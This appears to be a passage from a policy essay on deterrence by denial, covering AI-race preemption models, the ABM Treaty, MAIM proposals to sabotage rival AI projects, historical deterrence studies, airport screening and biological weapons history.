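A state may attack despite poor odds if it expects its position to deteriorate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The rival can promise not to abuse its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise later. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. If superintelligence gave the United States a decisive military lead over China, international pressure would no longer constrain the United States. Delaney therefore finds it hard to imagine any American promise made beforehand that would still be binding afterwards.

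*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme form of the fear of coming second. The rivals are deciding when to deploy advanced AI rather than whether to attack, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. Suppose that deploying early brings a 10% risk of a disaster that would reduce each country's payoff by 1,000, no matter which of them caused it. Winning the race is worth 50 and coming second is worth nothing. A country that deploys first expects 50 − 100 = −50, while one that waits as its rival deploys expects 0 − 100 = −100. Both therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did.

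A bigger disaster does not stop them. If each country lost 10,000 in the disaster, the two figures would be −950 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 50 because the risk is the same either way. Tan calls the conditions in which countries go ahead despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

The result depends heavily on each country being sure that its rival will deploy anyway. Tan mentions a different model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan proposes making reckless deployers liable for the harm and sharing the winner's prize. Sharing the prize makes waiting more tolerable, but a stronger defence does not. A defence that cuts an attacker's chance of success to 0.2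 will not deter a government that thinks it has no chance of surviving as a great power if it waits.

### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

Great powers' longest experience of denial has been with defences against nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began installing interceptor missiles around Moscow. The United States announced its own system, Sentinel, in 1967. Two years later Richard Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which was designed mainly to protect American missile silos.

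Each side looked for ways to get its warheads past the other's interceptors. American engineers put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. The Minuteman III carried three from 1970, and the submarine-launched Poseidon carried about ten from 1971. Britain had far fewer missiles and spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a package of decoys and toughened warheads designed to get past Moscow's defences. Missile defence was only one reason for multiple warheads. Planners also wanted each missile to hit more targets, and the United States kept multiple warheads after closing its one Safeguard site in 1976.

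Some invented figures show why even a modest shield worried the other side. Country A has 50 interceptors that never miss, and country B has 300 missiles with one warhead each. If B attacks first, 250 warheads get through. If A attacks first and destroys 85% of B's missiles, B has only 45 left to retaliate with, and the shield can stop them all. B's planners will notice that the shield hardly protects A unless A strikes first, whatever A's government says about its intentions, and in a crisis they may want to launch before they lose their missiles.

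B can restore its ability to retaliate by putting three warheads on each missile. The 45 surviving missiles then carry 135 warheads, and 85 get past A's 50 interceptors. B could instead keep one warhead on each missile and add nine decoys. If A cannot tell decoys from warheads, its interceptors face 450 objects and hit about five warheads on average, so about 40 get through.

However, multiple warheads create a new danger by giving both sides more reason to shoot first. B now has 900 warheads to attack A's missiles with, and each of B's missiles has become a better target because destroying one removes three warheads. Both sides have also spent a great deal of money.

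The United States and the Soviet Union tried to stop this in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. They gave up nationwide missile defence, deliberately leaving their populations exposed to each other's retaliation. Each could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned mobile, airborne, sea-based and space-based systems. It restricted where they could put large radars, which take years to build, so their construction would have given early warning of a nationwide shield. Each country could check most of this by satellite. According to the preamble, limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely.

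The treaty did more to ease the fear of a missile shield than to slow the arms race. An agreement signed on the same day froze the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries' stocks of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s. The argument about shields resumed in 1983, when Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against a large missile attack. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, called it a bid to disarm his country. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, proposed a sensible test for any such system. The defences should be able to survive an attack, and adding to them should cost less than adding the weapons to defeat them.

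The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and built a system of a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a North Korean attack. The system may well be useful against a country with few missiles. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, as an answer to American missile defence. Russia may have wanted some of them anyway, but they are still a clear example of a great power switching to different weapons as well as adding to the ones it has.

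AI has revived the subject, and Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could build a leak-proof missile shield or find an enemy's hidden submarines and mobile launchers. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. If Fearon is right, nuclear deterrence survives, but Rendall and colleagues add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to launch an attack.

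### The security dilemma and the compound balance

The missile race is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. The other state responds, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. By this argument, the dilemma should ease if states build weapons that are good only for defence. Sceptics reply that an aggressor can use a defensive posture to hide its intentions until it is ready to attack. Missile shields raise a further difficulty because an interceptor can make it safer for its owner to attack, even though the interceptor itself cannot attack anyone.

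The Course Correct tries to express this two-way relationship as a single number, the compound balance. The invented country that faced a balance of 3:1 when it attacked its mountainous neighbour is Countryland, and the neighbour is Nationplace. If Nationplace attacks instead, Countryland must spend six times as much to stop it, so that balance is 1:6. Multiplying the two gives:

3:1 × 1:6 = 1:2

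A result below 1 favours attack. Countryland might strike first even though attacking is expensive, because waiting for Nationplace to attack could be more expensive still. Now suppose that Countryland fortifies its border until stopping an attack costs it no more than the attack costs Nationplace. The second balance rises from 1:6 to 1:1, and the product becomes:

3:1 × 1:1 = 3:1

The essay concludes that both countries would prefer to attack at 1:2 and to defend at 3:1, but the arithmetic does not establish this. The compound balance is the product of the two countries' attack costs divided by the product of their defence costs, so a value of 1:2 means only that attacking is cheaper than defending for at least one of them. For example, if Nationplace needs 1 to attack and 3 to defend, the original ratios imply that Countryland needs 9 to attack and 6 to defend, so only Nationplace would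 find attack cheaper.

Like a single ratio, the product leaves out each country's wealth and what it wants. France could conquer Luxembourg very easily but has no wish to. The product also leaves out the value of surprise and the effect of beliefs. Nationplace will respond to what it thinks the fortifications can do, and it may be wrong.

Other countries can change the result. Countryland's fortifications also make a contagious weapon safer for another neighbour to use, and the compound balance with that neighbour might become 1:50. The geometric mean of 1:50 and 3:1 is about 1:4, so the overall balance in the region favours attack. Nobody knows whether averaging is the right way to combine such figures, and an average can hide the one relationship in which war is likely.

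### Vaccines and defensive research

A contagious weapon can infect the people who release it. When Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, he cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable" consequences, as Yelena Biberman recalls in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*. A government that can protect its own population has less reason to fear such consequences.

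Suppose a great power expects to gain 70 from releasing a contagious pathogen but to lose 60 when the disease comes back across its borders. The attack is worth 10, so the government prefers peace, which is worth 30. If it vaccinates its own people first and reduces the expected loss to 10, the attack is worth 60, more than peace. Like country A's missile shield, the vaccine makes first use safer for the attacker, even if the government bought it for protection.

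A rival may see a vaccination campaign as a sign of a planned attack. In December 2002, as the United States prepared for war with Iraq, George W. Bush ordered smallpox vaccinations for about half a million military personnel and offered them to health workers. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so the only plausible dangers were an attack or a laboratory accident. The aim was to protect people in case Iraq or terrorists had the virus, but a government that planned to release smallpox would have taken similar steps.

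The comparison with missile defence has limits. Vaccinating its own people does little to reduce an attacker's risk if the agent is not contagious, as with anthrax. Even a vaccinated country would suffer if its trading partners collapsed, and a spreading pathogen could evolve to make the vaccine less effective. A country can also share its vaccine with its rivals, which protects them and removes its own advantage in using the disease. Missile defence has no easy equivalent. Masks and air filters that everybody can buy raise much less suspicion than a secret stockpile against one unusual agent.

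Rivals are harder to reassure about defensive research, because testing a vaccine requires the pathogen, and researchers may also want to know how an enemy could alter it. In 2001 American journalists revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. They also revealed a Pentagon plan to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had altered, to see whether the American vaccine would stop it. American officials called the work defensive, but they would probably have been alarmed to find Russia running the same projects.

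The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention permits work on pathogens for protective and other peaceful purposes. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a laboratory was for, whereas satellites checking compliance with the ABM Treaty only had to find radars and launchers. The convention also has no formal system for verifying compliance. Biberman cites a count of at least 69 maximum-containment laboratories in operation, under construction or planned in 27 countries. Only one of those countries had effective oversight of research with both peaceful and military uses.

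Governments can exploit the ambiguity. In 2022 Russia accused the Pentagon of funding laboratories in Ukraine that aimed to spread pathogens through migrating birds, bats and other animals. The State Department called the accusation absurd. Biberman warns that repeated false alarms make states less likely to respond seriously to a real one. They also mean that a country expanding its biological defences in good faith cannot assume its rivals will believe it.

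### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage its AI projects. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and then wider hostilities. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, rivals threaten to act before the bid succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

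*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), classifies threats to attack an AI project as denial, because such attacks would lower the project's chance of success, and threats to attack anything else as punishment. MAIM therefore starts as denial and becomes punishment as it escalates. MIRI considers the later stages much more dangerous and doubts that the earlier ones would be enough to deter.

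The decision model suggests that denial may fail because the prize is large and a state loses little by trying and failing. Suppose AI dominance is worth 1,000 to a state, the project costs 10, and sabotage would return the state to its present position, worth 30. Racing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 1%, so sabotage would have to work about 99% of the time to deter it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises the same difficulty, that a state that halts its own project loses roughly what it would lose through sabotage.

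Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They say that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state, because the threat could steer that state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. This is reasonable, but much of it concerns limiting the harm from a race that deterrence has failed to prevent. They also doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected rivals to keep escalating, but that argument relies on punishment rather than denial.

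MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence, based partly on Michael Mazarr's work.

| Condition | MIRI's objection | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
|---|---|---|
| The unwanted act must cross the red line | Ordinary AI development could turn into dominance very quickly | Large numbers of AIs doing research without people are a usable line, and states can agree earlier ones |
| Rivals can monitor the line | Foreign governments cannot easily judge what a system can do | The process would probably take months or years, and inspections could help |
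| States can communicate the line | Progress comes in small steps, so no single step justifies sabotage | Some ambiguity can deter, and talks can make the line clearer |
| Sabotage can work | It would probably cause only delay | Data centres are large and exposed, and chip supply chains are fragile |
| The threat to use it is believable | Open attacks risk serious escalation | Small steps show resolve, and norms will change as the danger becomes clear |
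| The cost outweighs the gain | Delay is a small price beside world dominance | Protection is expensive, and rivals can escalate further |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead states to take unusual risks | A state that expected a strong response would not bid for dominance at all costs |

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* takes a more traditional list of conditions from the economist Thomas Schelling. It includes reassurance, which means the target must believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. Reassurance is not among MIRI's seven conditions, but it is a serious problem for MAIM, because a country that slows its AI work has to trust that its rivals will neither sabotage it anyway nor race ahead. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to carry out sabotage, it would probably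 also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to back down.

The red line condition is particularly hard to meet. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, so there may be no obvious moment for a rival to act as they go from helping researchers to replacing them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. Their example is the American power grid, which no cyberattack has taken down even though nobody has specified exactly what attack would bring a nuclear response. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

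AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines how well rivals can observe each other's AI progress. Counting chips and data centres may reveal little about improvements in algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said it had surprised them. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report, or in too many laboratories for them to watch. Spying could itself provoke a confrontation, especially if it looks like an attempt to steal the technology.

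False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. If a rival has a dangerous project in 5% of years, and spies detect it 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years, only about a third of the alarms would be real. A government could wait for better evidence, but if it believes that missing a real project would let its rival dominate it permanently, it may act on a false alarm and sabotage an ordinary cloud-computing centre. Because the rival knows this, it may strike first.

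Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say that this applies to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, but this does not show that a policy of sabotage reduces the danger. They hope the threat will persuade states to accept inspections, which would reduce mistakes. MIRI finds this circular, because states would need the inspections first to know when to carry out the threat.

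The target can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also protect its data centres so well that China saw no point in attacking them, which would be deterrence by denial in the usual sense.

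MAIM's supporters would discourage heavy protection of AI projects for much the same reason that the ABM Treaty limited missile shields. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists policies for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race, including placing data centres in remote areas, where rivals could hit them without killing many people, and not seeking the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security could also let criminals or smaller states steal a dangerous model.

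Some later proposals, by contrast, rely on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter AI-related conflict by making the United States more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience may alarm a rival less than a shield does. During the Cold War, missile submarines made each side's retaliation more certain without protecting its cities. But a data centre that can withstand sabotage protects a country's bid for dominance as well as its economy, so rivals may find it less reassuring than a submarine.

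Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will work at about 25%, the product of three estimates. The first is a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. The second is a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. The third is a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. These are one researcher's judgements about events without precedent, but they give a better idea of the uncertainty than a claim that MAIM will or won't work.

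### Why great powers may be the easiest attackers to deter

Most of these arguments concern wealth, high stakes or fear of a rival. There is still a good case that great powers are easier to deter than anyone else, because their intelligence services can recognise a strong defence and they have cities, trade and governments to lose. In the earlier example, the state held back at odds that the armed group accepted. A great power that is comfortable with its present position may need even better odds before attacking.

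Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training an AI system. They add that leaders without experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them less afraid of falling behind and so less inclined to attack.

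This record is better evidence for deterrence by punishment than by denial, since fear of nuclear retaliation could explain it even if vaccines and cyber defences had no effect. It also covers open war better than secret attacks. But a little extra doubt about success may be enough to deter a government that already dislikes risk, so a defence could help prevent an attack even if it would not deter one by itself.

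The case for denial depends on the status quo remaining tolerable to both the United States and China. MIRI doubts that it will for either, because China wants to match or overtake the United States in science and technology, and neither country is likely to accept being second in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also expect an AI race to make war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A defence that deters either country in ordinary times might therefore not deter it in such a crisis.

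## What past wars and terrorism show

Historians can sometimes use staff plans, minutes and memoirs to reconstruct what a government believed before it attacked. Terrorist groups leave fewer papers, but researchers can count their attacks before and after a new defence appears. Neither record concerns AI or disease, but together they provide much of the available evidence on how attackers respond to defences.

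### Quick victories and long wars

In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), the political scientist John Mearsheimer compared crises in which one large army considered attacking another. He studied why Britain and France did not attack Germany after declaring war in 1939, why Germany attacked them in 1940, and how Israel and Egypt planned their wars. He found that the attacker's strategy mattered more than the number of soldiers on each side. Leaders who expected a long war of attrition usually held back. Deterrence tended to fail when they thought they could break through and win quickly with few losses.

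Hitler wanted to attack France soon after Poland fell in September 1939. Mearsheimer said in a 2018 interview that the German generals at first prevented this because they doubted they could win. Their original plan would have sent the main force into Belgium, where it would have met the best Allied armies. Bad weather also caused delays. By the spring of 1940 they had a new plan, to send tanks through the Ardennes forest, where the French line was thin. They attacked in May, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. The Germans had found a way round the Allied defences, which had not become much weaker over the winter.

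*Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), by the political scientist Paul Huth, tests a similar idea on many more cases. Huth collected 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 in which one state threatened another and a third state tried to protect the target. The threatening state used force in 24 of them and held back in the other 34. Huth ran a probit analysis, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here an attack.

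Attackers were less likely to use force if the defender could deny them a quick and decisive victory. Defenders also did better when they answered the attacker's diplomatic and military moves in kind, and worse when they had backed down or refused all compromise in an earlier confrontation with the same opponent. In *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990), Huth and Bruce Russett report that the 1988 model classified 84% of the crises correctly, compared with 59% for guessing "no attack" every time. They had already found, in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), that deterrence succeeded more often when the local military balance favoured the defender.

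These results are about as close as anyone has come to measuring deterrence by denial, but they do not isolate it. Troops near a border block an invader, but they also show that the defender is willing to fight and, as Snyder conceded, they punish the invader.

Signorino and Tarar later fitted their model of an attack on an ally to the same 58 crises. They too found that attackers valued war less when the defenders had more troops at the scene or could reinforce them soon. The model matches 96% of the attackers' choices, but it would probably do less well on new cases because it has 21 parameters estimated from only 58 crises.

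Signorino and Tarar's most surprising result is that attackers valued war more when defenders had a large advantage in long-term strength, which includes population and industry. One explanation they give is that a defender with great resources but few troops will be harder to beat later, so an attacker would rather fight now. Many German officials thought this way about Russia before 1914. A government that announces an excellent defence years before it is ready might also tempt attackers to strike early.

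### Crises that never began

Every crisis in Huth's collection began with a threat, so it leaves out any state that looked at its neighbour's defences and decided against making one. Political scientists call preventing threats general deterrence, and preventing an attack after a threat has been made immediate deterrence. Fearon shows in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) that a factor that helps general deterrence can appear to harm immediate deterrence.

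Suppose 50 states face a strong defence and another 50 face a weak one. Each group has 10 states determined to change the status quo and 40 opportunists. The strong defence discourages all 40 opportunists and 5 of the determined states from making a threat. The other 5 make threats, and 4 of them attack. All 50 states facing the weak defence make threats, but 30 opportunists back down when the defender mobilises, and the other 20 states attack.

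The strong defence faced 4 attacks and the weak one 20, but a researcher who looked only at crises would conclude that the strong defence failed 80% of the time and the weak one only 40%.

Fearon's historical examples are about whether a defender would fight, not whether it would win, but the reasoning is similar. In 1903 Germany used gunships to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting the United States to stay out. When the United States gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from certain that Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought from the start that Russia was about as likely to fight as not. Russia's mobilisation convinced him that it would, but did not stop him, because he had already accepted that risk. By the same reasoning, a defence may have more effect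 in a crisis if the attacker has not already allowed for it.

Scholars also disagree about what happened in individual crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed Huth and Russett's cases and accepted only 10 as real attempts at deterrence. At most two of those (20%) succeeded, compared with 59% in Huth and Russett's count. Fearon points out that both pairs used the same basic definition of deterrence. But Huth and Russett judged intentions from public threats and troop movements, whereas Lebow and Stein wanted stronger historical evidence that the attacker was serious about attacking and the defender about resisting.

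Small decisions about how to classify a case can turn a deterrence failure into a success. Lebow and Stein treated Egypt's attempt to deter an Israeli attack on Syria in 1967 as a short-lived success, because it held for about a week. Huth and Russett counted it as a failure, because Israel did attack Syria that June. But Huth and Russett counted Israeli threats against Syria in another crisis as a success even though Syria intervened, because the fighting killed fewer than 200 to 250 people.

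Huth and Russett objected that some crises have no documents showing what the attacker intended, and that keeping only serious attackers biases the sample. Fearon's argument supports the second objection, because opportunists are the easiest attackers to deter and a list without them will contain mostly failures. Both the 20% and the 59% figures leave out the crises that never began, so neither measures how often defences deter. Researchers could reduce this problem by following pairs of rivals year by year, through quiet periods as well as crises. In 1990 Huth and Russett reported that they had been working on such a study for two years.

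### Attacking at bad odds

Some governments attack even though they think they will probably lose. Mearsheimer cites Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 and Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973.

In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports to Japan. Japan's leaders knew that American industry was far larger than their own. But without oil they could not continue their war in China, and they expected the military balance to worsen the longer they waited. They hoped that a heavy blow to the American fleet would persuade Washington to accept a settlement.

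Egypt's leaders knew in 1973 that Israel was stronger, so they planned only to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land on the far side and wait for other powers to impose a ceasefire. Israel's defences were too strong for Egypt to retake the whole Sinai peninsula, but they did not stop it from attacking for a smaller gain. Mearsheimer calls this a limited aims strategy. He considers it unattractive because limited wars tend to grow, but says leaders choose it anyway when political pressure for war is strong enough.

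In his 2018 work on deterrence at RAND, Michael Mazarr also puts the attacker's motives first. He argues that many aggressors act because they fear what will happen if they do nothing, rather than because they see an easy gain. Extra troops may even confirm such an aggressor's fears, so a defender may do better to improve the aggressor's alternative to war, as in Zagare's example.

This insight is difficult to use before a war. Afterwards, almost any failure of deterrence can look like the work of a highly motivated attacker. To avoid circular reasoning, an analyst needs evidence of the motive other than the attack itself, such as the oil embargo in Japan's case. Mearsheimer made a forecast of this kind in 2018, saying that China would probably be hard to deter in a crisis over Taiwan because it is so committed to ending the island's independence.

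### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows that a strong defence can fail to deter an attacker who underestimates it. On the first morning, Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport near Kyiv while armoured columns drove towards the city. The plan depended on Ukraine's government collapsing within days. Instead, Ukrainian forces held Kyiv, and by early April Russia had withdrawn from the north of the country.

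Much of Ukraine's strength was public knowledge. Its army had been fighting in the east for eight years, NATO countries had helped train it, and the United States and Britain had openly supplied anti-tank missiles. But no one could measure in advance how hard Ukrainians would fight or how poorly Russian commanders would supply their columns. Many American officials also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, so wishful thinking cannot fully explain Russia's misjudgement. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 with almost no fighting, which probably made another quick victory seem likely.

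British and French defences in 1939 turned out to be weaker than German generals had feared, but they still helped to delay a German attack for eight months.

Western support may also have given Russia mixed signals. In Signorino and Tarar's analysis, attackers valued war less when the defender supplied more of the threatened state's weapons. But defenders who supplied more weapons were less likely to fight for that state, perhaps because they sent arms as an easier alternative to fighting. In December 2021, as Russian troops gathered on the border, President Joe Biden ruled out sending American forces to Ukraine unilaterally.

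Russia might still have attacked Ukraine even if it had estimated the country's defences better. Vladimir Putin had claimed in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and he may have thought that Russia was losing Ukraine permanently. He might have accepted poor odds, as Japan's leaders did, or launched a more limited attack, as Egypt's did. Ukraine's defences were also uneven. Russian troops advancing from Crimea took the city of Kherson in about a week, so an accurate estimate might have encouraged an attack in the south.

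### Metal detectors and hijackers

Evidence from terrorism has one advantage over evidence from wars because governments introduced some defences on known dates. American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

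In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler looked at what terrorists did instead, using quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind (vector autoregression), then estimated whether those numbers shifted after each of six new policies (intervention analysis).

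After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. According to the University of Alabama, other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so the total number of incidents did not change. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, also found fewer hijackings and more hostage-taking of other kinds. They detected no effect from international agreements against terrorism.

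Even when terrorists replace each attack of one kind with an attack of another, the harm can change a great deal. If 15 kidnappings of one person each replace 15 hijackings of planes carrying 80 people each, the number of hostages falls from 1,200 to 15. If assassinations replace the hijackings, more people may die, because hijackers often released their passengers unharmed.

Denial was probably not the only reason hijackings fell. Screening also raised the fear of punishment, because a passenger caught with a gun could go to prison. Many hijackers had hoped for refuge in Cuba, but in February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers. Some American hijackers were fugitives or wanted a ransom, and had no political campaign to continue through other kinds of attack. They may therefore have been easier to deter than the transnational terrorists Enders and Sandler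 studied.

In *Deterrence by Denial: Theory and Practice* (2021), a collection edited by Alex Wilner and Andreas Wenger, John Sawyer proposes the term "dissuasion by denial" for defences against terrorism. His definition, quoted in Air University Press' review of the book, is about changing how attackers see their ability to reach "a given target using a given tactic". Metal detectors fit this definition well because they made hijacking with a gun look difficult without making kidnapping look harder.

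Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, distinguishes deterring terrorism as a tactic, which means discouraging a particular kind of attack, from deterring it as a strategy, which means persuading a group to stop relying on terrorism or never to start. Enders and Sandler's results suggest that airport screening deterred a tactic but did little to deter the strategy.

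Al-Qaeda kept targeting aviation but changed its methods. The hijackers of September 2001 used short knives. Later that year, an attacker hid a bomb in his shoes, but it failed to explode properly. In 2006, British police arrested a group that planned to carry liquid explosives onto planes. In 2009, another attacker hid a bomb in his underwear, and it also failed to explode properly. Screening evidently did not deter al-Qaeda from trying to attack planes, but it pushed the group towards small, awkward devices that were harder to set off, and it probably saved many lives.

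Few other reliable tests exist. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. The reviewers concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may displace terrorists to bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking. Fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats did not appear to reduce attacks on them. This may partly be another selection effect, because governments are most likely to fortify the embassies they expect terrorists to attack.

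### Missile defence in Israel and Japan

Supporters of deterrence by denial often cite modern missile defence, which is expensive, visible and sometimes very effective. In Wilner and Wenger's collection, Dima Adamsky describes how Israel moved towards defence after its strategists saw that punitive operations were losing their deterrent effect, and Jonathan Trexel discusses Japan's missile defences against North Korea. Richard Marsh, in a review for Air University Press, finds both chapters unconvincing. He objects that Adamsky never connects Israel's defences to an enemy deciding not to go through with an attack, or examines how Israel's enemies understood those defences, and that Trexel's argument has a similar gap.

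Israel began using Iron Dome, its system against short-range rockets, in 2011. Hamas and other groups in Gaza fired more than 4,000 rockets during 11 days in May 2021, roughly as many as during seven weeks of war in 2014. Israel reported that Iron Dome stopped about 90% of the rockets it tried to intercept. The system therefore protected many people without ending the rocket fire. A group can gain even from a rocket that hits nothing, because a simple rocket costs far less than an interceptor and still sends people to shelters.

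Iran attacked Israel with more than 300 drones and missiles in April 2024. Israel, the United States and other countries stopped nearly all of them. In October Iran attacked again, this time with about 180 ballistic missiles. These fly much faster than drones, and more of them got through. Iran's leaders seem to have responded to the first failure by changing weapons. They may also have cared more about being seen to retaliate than about how much they destroyed.

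There might have been even more attacks on Israel without its defences, so this evidence does not prove that they deter nobody. Interception can also keep a conflict smaller by reducing the pressure on Israel to retaliate. This is a substantial benefit, but it comes from limiting harm after an attack has begun.

North Korea has never fired a missile at a target in Japan, either before or after Japan deployed interceptors. Japan also relies on an American promise to retaliate, so its safety could be due to the threat of punishment, to denial, or to North Korea having no wish to attack. Since Japan built its defences, North Korea has developed more missiles, of more kinds, including some that manoeuvre to avoid interceptors. Marsh asks for detailed histories that show why denial, and not something else, shaped an enemy's decision. For Japan, such a history would need evidence from inside the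 North Korean government.

### What applies to AI and biological attack

Governments on both sides misjudged Ukraine's army, although armies are fairly easy to observe. An attacker could misjudge a health service or a computer network even more easily. According to the Air University Press review, Martin Libicki argues that attackers in cyberspace can find out whether a target is impenetrable only by trying to penetrate it. Marsh replies that attackers in every kind of conflict face similar uncertainty. He is right, but attackers can usually learn more about an army without attacking it than they can about a health service or a computer network.

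An invader whose attack fails loses soldiers and equipment and can hardly deny having attacked, whereas someone whose secret attack fails may lose almost nothing. The crises Huth studied all involved open threats between states, so his findings are a poor guide to secret attackers. They are more relevant to an open war in which AI is used.

In 2018 Mearsheimer did not expect AI to make conventional deterrence more or less likely to work. But he thought it an open question whether a cyberattack could paralyse an army that depends on its communications networks and give victory to the side that struck first. If leaders came to believe this, they could again expect a quick and easy win. A defender could make that look less likely by showing in exercises that its forces can fight without their networks.

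Metal detectors had several advantages that defenders will find hard to reproduce. Every passenger had to pass through one, everybody knew it was there, and a hijacker who set it off could be under arrest within minutes. Companies that make DNA to order can come fairly close if they check their customers and the sequences ordered, but these checks will deter only attackers who cannot get the DNA from a less careful company or make it themselves.

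Attackers who face strong biological defences are as likely to look for other methods as those who faced aviation security, but this may not be a bad result. Sin describes attempts to deter a group from acquiring chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons during a war against it. If good biological defences lead such a group to use guns and bombs instead of a contagious pathogen, it may carry out as many attacks, but the worst of them will probably kill far fewer people.

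## What the history of biological weapons shows

Governments have prepared for biological warfare far more often than they have waged it. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) counts about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed ways to spread agents over large areas, and only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale. To give defences some of the credit for the small number of attacks, a historian needs a case in which someone wanted to attack but decided against it because the target was protected.

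### Japan's attacks on China

In the early 1940s Unit 731, a Japanese army unit, contaminated wells and dropped plague-carrying fleas on Chinese cities. At Ningbo, in October 1940, the fleas started an outbreak that killed about 100 people. Local officials isolated the sick and burned down the affected district, which kept the plague from spreading much further. Their success did not deter Japan, which attacked Changde in a similar way a year later. Estimates of total deaths from the unit's attacks range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, partly because the war was also spreading the same diseases.

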